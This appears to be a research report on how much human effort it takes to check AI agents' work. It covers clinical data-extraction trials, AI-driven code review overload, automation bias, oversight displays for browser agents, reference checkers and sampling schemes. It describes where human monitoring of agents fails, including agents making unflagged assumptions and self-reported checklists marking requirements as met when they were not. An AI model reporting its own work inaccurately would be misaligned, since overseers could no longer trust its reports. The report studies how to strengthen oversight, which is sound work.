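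Models tend to leave things out. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested how well several models extract data from clinical trials. Most of what they extracted was correct, but they consistently omitted key information. Customised instructions raised the share of the available information they found by up to 15%. A checker could find those omissions by reading the papers the models had been given, but would have to search the wider literature to find a study missing from a literature review.

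### Tasks that are cheap to check

Some answers are much quicker to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633 can take two dozen divisions. Once someone suggests 89 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer.

Machine-checked proofs, like the one in the terminal tests, have the same advantage. A mathematician may need months to find a proof that software can check quickly. A sum is also easy to check, because a spreadsheet can redo it with almost no effort. In both cases a fixed rule determines whether the answer is right, and the checker doesn't need to know how the agent got there.

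Even these checks cover only the question as stated. A valid proof may prove a different theorem from the one needed, and a correctly added total may count the same field trial twice.

A literature review has no comparable test. If the agent concludes that grass strips work on most soils, the official can't tell whether that is right without knowing what the studies found. A risk judgement can be even harder to check. Suppose an agent estimates a 2% chance that a dam will fail within 20 years. If the dam is still standing after 20 years, that fits an estimate of 10% as well as one of 2%. To check the estimate now, an engineer has to go through the design, the inspections and the flood records, which is the same work as making the estimate.

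Many tasks involve both quick and slow checks. In the Red List example, comparing the frog's area of occupancy of 400 km² with the threshold of 500 km² takes seconds, but confirming the 400 km² figure means going back to the records of where people have seen the frog.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base an economic theory on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. In their model, the automation cost falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The verification cost depends on human time and experience, and on how long people must wait to learn whether an output was right. They think this difference explains why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

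The theory divides work into four zones. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Industrial | Low | Affordable | Adding up nitrate measurements |
| Runaway Risk | Low | Unaffordable | Reviewing all the evidence on grass strips in a week |
| Human Artisan | High | Affordable | Photographing a rare tortoise at a proposed gas well |
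| Pure Tacit | High | Unaffordable | Judging whether farmers will cooperate with a new rule |

Catalini and colleagues predict that the Runaway Risk Zone will grow, because agents are improving faster than people's capacity to check them. They also expect organisations to use more unverified output, because the organisation benefits from the speed while others bear much of the harm. Deloitte's Australian report fits this prediction in one respect, since the firm saved time on its footnotes and left others to find the errors.

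The theory's account of verification is theoretical rather than measured, and it may be too pessimistic. Tools can also reduce the effort of checking, as proof-checking software has done. Catalini and colleagues partly accept this, since they urge companies and governments to invest in verification.

### Rebuilding the context

An expert who did not do the work usually needs extra time to understand it. Suppose a hydrologist checks the agent's review and notices that it leaves out a 2016 trial. The agent may have failed to find the trial, or it may have read the trial and excluded it because it lasted less than the two years the ministry requires. If the agent kept no record of its reasons, the hydrologist has to find the trial, read it and apply the ministry's rules. Someone who did the review by hand would have made that decision once, while reading the paper.

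The hydrologist may also need to work out that two articles describe the same trial, or that "treatment B" in one table means a 15-metre strip. Expertise makes these questions easier to answer, but the hydrologist can't know from expertise alone what the agent did. The time condition leaves out one benefit of doing the work by hand, which is that a person who has read all 60 sources can answer the minister's questions about them.

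Catalini and colleagues worry that there will be fewer experts who can check agents' work. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, and agents are taking over those parts, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, mentions research that found that employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in roles exposed to AI. That is consistent with the concern, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

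### More code than people can review

Software development provides the best records of what happens when AI produces more work than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

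The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer made 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were writing code. But the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

As a result, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If the 89% applies to early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total grew to 3.1 times its original size while the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

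The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had little time left for detailed reviews, though some may have read the changes carefully and had nothing to add.

Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size. That includes waiting time, so reviewers didn't necessarily work 20% longer. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written changes, but did not ask for more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written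 code. In either case, the extra effort per change is modest, and the rise in the number of changes matters much more.

The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet.

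The company therefore got more work done without checking all of it as thoroughly as before. That may be reasonable for software, where automated tests catch some mistakes and a developer can quickly undo a bad change. But an agency that has issued a rule based on an invented article may have to redo the whole decision. He and colleagues regard the company's productivity gains as an upper bound, because its unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects made it an unusually favourable case.

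### Measured time and estimated time

In a trial in early 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

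Checking accounted for part of the slowdown. In screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing or cleaning up AI output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also spent time writing instructions and waiting for answers. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. They could do these tasks quickly by hand, and they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

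Those results are now out of date. In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up that used newer tools and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. It calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

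The first trial still shows that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. The developers in the trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing the tasks, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them slower.

Surveys by companies that sell business software rely on estimates like these, and Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes several. In one by Sage, which sells accounting software, 48% of finance professionals said they spent at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19% said they spent more than 30. Foxit, which sells document software, found that executives thought AI saved them 4 hours and 36 minutes a week but spent 4 hours and 20 minutes checking its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Workday estimated that correcting and rewriting poor output used up 37% of the time AI saved.

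These figures suggest that checking takes a lot of time, but they are weak evidence of how much. The companies have products to sell, and nobody timed the respondents. In its own survey work, METR (2026) warned in May that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Finance staff also checked figures before they had AI, so some of the hours they reported may not be new.

### Data extraction in systematic reviews

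Trials of data extraction in medicine offer better evidence on checking AI's work with scientific sources. In data extraction, reviewers copy details from each study, such as the number of patients and the results, into a standard table. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner (2025) collected error rates from earlier studies: 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data, 16% to 24% when a second person checked the first one's work, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted the data independently.

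Medical reviewers often assign two people to data extraction. Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews and sets standards for them, requires two people to extract outcome data independently, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026). Teams with less time or money may have one person extract the data and another check it.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested replacing one of the people with AI. In six real systematic reviews, covering 63 studies and 9,341 items of data, one team extracted the data without AI. In the other team, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked it. Adjudicators who didn't know which team had produced which version then compared the two.

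The AI-assisted data were 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for the human-only data. Major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions, affected 2.5% of items in the AI-assisted data and 2.7% in the human-only data. The adjudicators went back to the original papers only where the two versions differed, so they would have missed any mistake the two versions shared. Even so, the trial gives no sign that AI assistance made the data worse.

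It also saved time in five of the six reviews. The table gives the median minutes per study, from Gartlehner's presentation of the results.

| Subject of the review | Human only | AI plus human check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital-acquired infections | 111 | 85 |
| Healthy lifestyle interventions | 184 | 106 |
| Putting mental health programs into practice | 173 | 101 |
| Care for bereaved people | 111 | 83 |
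| Nerve blocks for pain after surgery | 60 | 85 |
| Preventing tobacco use | 113 | 45 |
| All studies | 125 | 84 |

AI assistance saved 41 minutes per study overall, or about a third of the time. The exception was the review of nerve blocks, where the AI-assisted team took 25 minutes longer. The human-only team had worked faster on that review than on any other, so there was less time to save. That review covered only eight studies, though, and the researchers found it hard to track time consistently throughout the trial.

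Missed data were the most common error with both methods, at 5.5% of items with AI and 6.5% without. Fabricated data were much rarer, at 0.8% and 0.5%. Checkers therefore failed to catch many omissions, even though they had the paper and a list of what to look for.

A smaller trial found a time saving that may have been due to chance. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) asked five infectious disease specialists in Japan to summarise and assess papers on mpox. The task took an average of 27.5 minutes with a summary from OpenAI's o3 model and 34.5 minutes without one. After adjusting for differences between people and papers, the researchers estimated that the summary saved 7.9 minutes, with a confidence interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost.

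One specialist judged every summary in both groups accurate, but there were only 20, and the specialist considered their general meaning rather than each detail. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably half or less of a typical paper. The specialists worked from its summary, and the trial's published procedure includes no separate step for comparing the summary with the full paper. The 27.5 minutes may therefore leave out much of the checking that a policy document would need. The specialists also assessed the papers and proposed clinical actions without AI, which limited how much time AI could save.

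Both trials tested models that developers have since replaced. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* describes a plan for a similar comparison, which will use Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 medical trials and measure accuracy and agreement, but not time.

Data extraction is also only one step in a review. Saving 41 minutes per study would save about 14 hours in a review of 20 studies. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* cites an average of 67.3 weeks to complete and publish a systematic review, with five authors. That includes waiting time, but a review still involves much more work than extraction. In the extraction trials, somebody had already chosen the papers, so nobody had to search for missing ones, and a checker could compare most items with a particular paper.

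### When equal effort is a fair claim

For a job like the ministry's review, it is fair to say that checking takes as long as doing the work. Most of the work is finding and reading the sources, and the official has to do the same to vouch for every claim and be sure that nothing important is missing. None of the trials above timed a full check of this kind, so this is an inference from what the task involves.

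Removing the search from the job changes the comparison only slightly. If the ministry already has an agreed list of 60 real sources, the review takes 26 hours by hand and 24 with the agent, because the official still has to read everything.

The claim fails more clearly if two people would have worked on the review anyway. Suppose a colleague normally repeats the search and reading for every review an official writes. The work then takes a total of 66 hours by hand, but 36 if the agent replaces the first person and the ministry keeps one full human check. Gartlehner and colleagues tested roughly this arrangement, and their accuracy figures support it for data extraction. The figures don't show that one agent and one person would find as many relevant studies as two people.

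Checking also takes less time than doing the work when the result is easy to test. If the official asks an agent to convert 60 tables of nitrate measurements into the same units, a spreadsheet can recalculate every value in moments, while converting them by hand might take a day.

In other cases, checking takes longer than doing the work. An expert on grass strips might write a short briefing from ten familiar papers in five hours. If an agent writes the briefing from 60 sources, many of them new to the expert, reading those sources to check it could take several times as long.

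An organisation can save time by checking less. If the official confirms only that the 60 sources exist, the ministry spends at most 6 hours on the review instead of 36, but it leaves the rest of the checking to outsiders.

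## What human reviewers miss

A reviewer who takes the time to check an agent's work may still approve a mistake. In a controlled study, people checking an agent's answers accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Physicians also do worse when AI advice contains errors, even after training in how to question it. But reviewers catch many errors, particularly when they know the subject or something prompts them to look in the right place.

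### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An official makes the first kind of error by copying an agent's wrong nitrate figure, and the second by failing to notice that the agent left out a trial.

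*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

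### Three studies of people checking an agent

A person reviewing an agent's work has more to look at than a single suggestion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent uses a web browser under a person's supervision. The program shows the agent's plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

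In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium passes.

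The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Participants found the agent's record long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result, or opened the record only if something in the result seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

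The researchers then tried shorter displays. In the second study, participants judged answers that an agent running GPT-4o had already produced. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study. They used three displays:

- a flowchart of the agent's actions
- a short written justification with links to screenshots ("citation")
- a checklist of what the task required, with a list of the agent's assumptions ("specification")

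The researchers made the displays by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

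The clearest result is that participants were much better at confirming right answers (92% across the three displays) than at catching wrong ones (52%). Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences between displays. Participants' times include thinking aloud.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the agent's plan, not whether the agent carried out each step properly. In the grass-strip review, searching three databases, excluding short trials and averaging the rest is a sensible plan even if the agent misread half the trials.

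For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the checklist and assumptions to highlighted parts of the full record. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had apparently met. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running GPT-5, four with the new display and four with the original. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

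| Measure | Original display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

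Participants found errors 41 seconds faster with the new display, but did not find more. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because participants rejected two right answers with the original one.

The new display also made participants more confident in their mistakes. With the original display, they had been noticeably less sure when accepting wrong answers than right ones, and a manager could have used those doubts to decide which answers to recheck. With the new display, the difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, since some marked requirements the agent had not met.

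The study was small. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved in finding errors includes zero, and the interval for the extra confidence in wrong answers barely excludes it. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays.

### Physicians reviewing AI advice

Experts in their own field can also accept wrong answers, especially when a citation seems to support those answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported the system's answer, then kept or changed their own.

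With the system's help, the 46 physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of them improved. Across 736 decisions, the group corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The danger was greatest when the physician was right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought that none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases (35%) when at least one citation seemed to support it.

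These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations to answers, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the result suggests that opening the source is not always enough. A reviewer may find a relevant passage and stop before checking the rest of the claim.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

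The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. These scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with errors was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

### Why wrong answers look right

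People often judge the quality of work by how well it is written. If a junior official writes a confused paragraph about soil chemistry, a manager has a reason to check it, but an agent can write a clear paragraph about a paper it never opened. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a similar idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

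The closest evidence is about explanations rather than fluency. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, participants followed wrong AI suggestions more often when these came with written reasoning. Highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts were generally less accurate when these contained planted errors.

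Correct items also build trust. Suppose 2 of the 60 sources in the ministry's review don't support the agent's claims, and an official opens 20 sources at random. There is a 44% chance that all 20 will support the claims. If they do, the official has good evidence that the agent is fairly reliable, and may read the other 40 less carefully or not at all.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI-written clinical summaries, citing research that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reviewer who checks one item at a time can miss errors this rare, but they add up over thousands of documents. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to establish trust. It had no comparison group without them, so it doesn't show how much they affected the results.

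Finally, a reviewer may share an assumption that the agent never stated. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A participant in the second study complained about an agent's citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

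The same could happen with the grass strips. If both the agent and the official treat the strips only as a way to control fertiliser, neither will check whether they also keep pesticides out of the water. A list of the agent's assumptions can help reviewers find errors, as it did for some participants in the second study, but it can include only the assumptions that somebody has recognised.

### Approval without real review

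Institutions can make these problems worse by setting tight deadlines. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI support to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they gave up a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The study had too little data for a full statistical test. A deadline may harm a review of 60 sources more, because an official without enough time can't open them all.

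A signature doesn't show that the person who signed has read the document, let alone its sources. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians changed nothing in 143 of 960 notes that AI had drafted from their conversations with patients. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the figure doesn't measure how many physicians signed without reading.

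Published errors are further indirect evidence of weak review. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 articles that software had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. It found at least one invented claim in 41% of the articles classed as AI-generated and 5% of the others. Somebody presumably approved each article, but the study did not observe the editing.

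Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court case in which a lawyer cited nonexistent cases and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside. The trial judge may have assumed that the lawyer had looked up the cases, much as Deloitte and its client could each assume that the other had checked the footnotes.

People take less care when they share a duty with others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If one careful reviewer catches 60% of errors, two who work independently would catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 30%, together they would catch 51%, fewer than one careful reviewer working alone.

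There is little evidence that diffusion of responsibility leads people to accept AI-written documents uncritically. Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, a copy of the registry entry for a trial of 44 physicians, lists it as a possible cause of uncritical acceptance, but each physician was responsible for his or her own answers. The court case and the Deloitte reports are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

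A reviewer also needs the power to stop a document. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes effective review from advisory review, in which a reviewer can reject work that still goes ahead. Jarmak would assign responsibility only to people who have control. The book is about software, but the point also applies to an official who receives a consultant's report the day before the minister announces its findings.

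### When human review works

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI-written draft of an emergency note that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who checked the draft removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This was only one error, and invented treatment is probably easier to spot than missing information. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, though speech-recognition software had produced those notes.

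People don't automatically adopt AI drafts in their everyday work. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They ignored the AI draft in 42% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in only about a quarter. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that the notes of physicians who received AI assessments were practically indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence that the physicians didn't copy the assessments, but it could also mean that they took little notice of them.

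Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that several studies that found this bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Four studies found no such bias, and all four gave experts tasks from their own field. A specialist with time to read the policy paper under review may therefore do better than these workers.

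How AI output is presented also affects reviewers' accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. When they saw only the evidence it had gathered, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on claims it had misjudged. Other displays raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

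However, hiding the AI's answers can make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on difficult questions. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, with no clear benefit when it was wrong. Splitting the question into smaller tasks without showing the AI's answers avoided this imbalance. But on questions the AI had answered correctly, people who worked this way were 25.1 points less accurate than those who saw the two answers.

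Warnings about particular cases can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial of 44 physicians, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The ratings came from three other language models, so such ratings can warn reviewers only about errors those models detect.

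## Ways to make checking cheaper

Reviewers can shorten each check by using software that looks up references or by having agents quote their sources. They can also check fewer items, through random sampling or selective review, or have a second AI model do some of the checking. All of these methods miss some errors, and most can't find a study that the agent left out.

### Automatic reference checks

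A reference checker is a program that searches bibliographic indexes for each entry in a document's reference list. *CheckIfExist* (2026) introduces an open-source checker that searches three indexes and returns a result within seconds. If the checker worked perfectly, it would save the environment ministry nearly all of the two hours needed to confirm that the 60 sources in its review exist.

Someone has to deal with the false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references had problems, such as a wrong title, an identifier that didn't work or a source that nobody could find.

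| Checker | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged by mistake (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

In a test on three documents, RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged about half of the sound ones. The rates are rough because the test was so small, but at those rates RefChecker would flag about 37 of the 67 references in South Africa's draft AI policy: the six known fabrications and 31 others. Somebody would still have to look up all 37. Badalova and Mayr attribute RefChecker's mistakes partly to badly extracted PDF text and partly to gaps in the indexes.

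Investigating a flag can take much longer than raising it. *Testing Our Foundations* picked out 904 references to publications in its field, and software found no matching title for 239 of them. The researchers set aside those with a credible publication record, and a second reviewer searched databases, publishers' websites and the wider web for the rest. They called a reference fabricated only after repeated searches had failed.

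Anyone choosing a checker should ask about its false alarms as well as its misses. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested its checker only on references already known to be fake. A program that flagged every reference would score 100% on that test. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't measure false alarms.

A lookup can confirm that a cited source exists, but not that it supports the text. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions, almost all of the cited identifiers existed. Two language models then compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. One judged that the paper didn't support the claim in 15.9% of the real citations, and the other put the figure at 10.6%. Both figures may be too high, because the support could have been in the rest of the paper.

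Lookups will catch fewer invented references if newer models produce fewer of them. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, in which the latest models almost never cited nonexistent sources. The analysis was a blog post without peer review, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier test in which five models from 2026, working without search, named untraceable papers in about a third of their responses. People also still use older models. For now a lookup is worth doing because it takes so little effort, but it would save at most 2 of the 36 hours in the ministry's review.

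### A passage for every claim

Reducing the 20 hours of reading could save much more time. If the agent attaches the exact passage that supports each claim, the official can start there instead of searching the whole paper.

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a strict version of this. Its agents collect facts about published battery experiments, such as cell chemistry and test temperature, from web pages and papers. For each value, the agent must copy out a supporting quotation or write that the source doesn't state it. It isn't allowed to guess the chemistry from a dataset's name, even if the guess would probably be right. Software then searches the source for the quotation and rejects the value if the words aren't there.

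That search is exact and takes little effort, but it proves only that the quotation is real. Someone still has to compare the quotation with the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines medical claims backed by quotations, distinguishes between claims that overstate the quotation and claims that add something to it. Suppose an agent quotes the sentence "Strips reduced nitrate by 25% in summer." Claiming that strips reduce nitrate by 25% all year would overstate the finding, while claiming that they reduce it by 25% in summer and cost farmers little would add a point about cost.

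Suppose the official needs 5 minutes to read a passage and the text around it, and 20 minutes to read a whole source. Checking 60 passages instead of 60 whole sources then takes 5 hours rather than 20, which cuts the full review from 36 hours to 21. These times are assumed, and the saving shrinks if the official has to read more to understand the passage.

Quotations don't reveal omissions, so the official still has to spend 10 hours searching. Zhu and colleagues also point out that their method can't detect when a source is wrong.

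Telling a model to cite more does not replace this kind of check. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four AI systems. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid references, while those written under looser instructions more often had unsupported claims. A model that must give a reference for every sentence may invent some if the references are not checked.

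### Random sampling

A reviewer who can't check everything can check a random sample. If exactly six of the 67 sources in South Africa's draft were fabricated, the chance that a random sample of 20 would contain none of them is

(61 × 60 × … × 42) ÷ (67 × 66 × … × 48) ≈ 0.11

The top line counts down from the 61 real references and the bottom line from all 67, with 20 numbers in each. So the department would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one false reference by checking 20. The chance falls quickly as errors become rarer.

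| False references among the 67 | Check 10 | Check 20 | Check 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 64% | 89% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 39% | 66% | 94% |
| 2 | 28% | 51% | 84% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 60% |

In the ENISA threat report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. A random sample of 20 footnotes would have included at least one of them about 67% of the time.

Checking a sample of references can show that a document contains false ones, but it will usually miss most of them. A check of 20 of South Africa's 67 references would find fewer than two of the six false ones on average, so finding even one is a reason to check all the others. A sample with no false references is only limited evidence that the rest are real, because even if seven of the 67 were false, about one such sample in fourteen would contain none of them.

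The reviewer has to choose the sample at random. Models cite well-known papers more accurately than obscure ones, so a reviewer who picks familiar titles will tend to check the references the agent was most likely to get right.

Sampling makes little sense for checking that sources exist. At two minutes each, 20 sources take 40 minutes and all 67 take two and a quarter hours, which is little time for a national policy. Sampling is more useful when the official has to read the sources to check that they support the claims. At 20 minutes each, 20 sources take under 7 hours and all 67 take more than 22. If each source supports one claim, the table applies to unsupported claims in the same way as to false references.

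### Selective review

Random sampling treats every item alike. Selective review sends people the items that the agent is least sure about and accepts the rest unread. Zhu and colleagues have their agents give each value a confidence score between 0 and 1. Values below a chosen threshold go to a reviewer. If the reviewer corrects every mistake, the errors that remain are

residual error = error rate among accepted items × share of items accepted

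Suppose an agent extracts 500 values from field trials. The ministry accepts 400 of them unread, so an official has to review only the other 100. If 1.5% of the unread values are wrong, six errors remain, and the residual error is 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.012, or 1.2% of the 500 values.

A higher threshold for accepting answers without review lets fewer errors through but gives people more to read. Zhu and colleagues set a high threshold for important facts, such as a battery's chemistry, and a lower one for minor descriptions, so people review almost all of the important facts. The ministry could likewise review every nitrate result but accept most farm names without review.

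The method depends on the agent's confidence being well calibrated, which means that about 98% of the values it scores at 0.98 are correct. If the agent is overconfident, 6% of the accepted values might be wrong instead of 1.5%, leaving the ministry with 24 errors instead of six. The official would notice nothing unusual because they would still receive the same 100 values to review.

Checking a random sample of the accepted values can expose this. If the official checks 40 of the 400, the chance of finding at least one of the 24 errors is about 93%. If there were only six errors, the chance would be 47%. Finding several errors would strongly suggest that the agent's confidence scores are too high.

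The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose 20 of the 100 reviewed values are wrong and the official catches half of them. Ten errors get through in addition to the original six, so most of the remaining errors are in the values that a person has checked.

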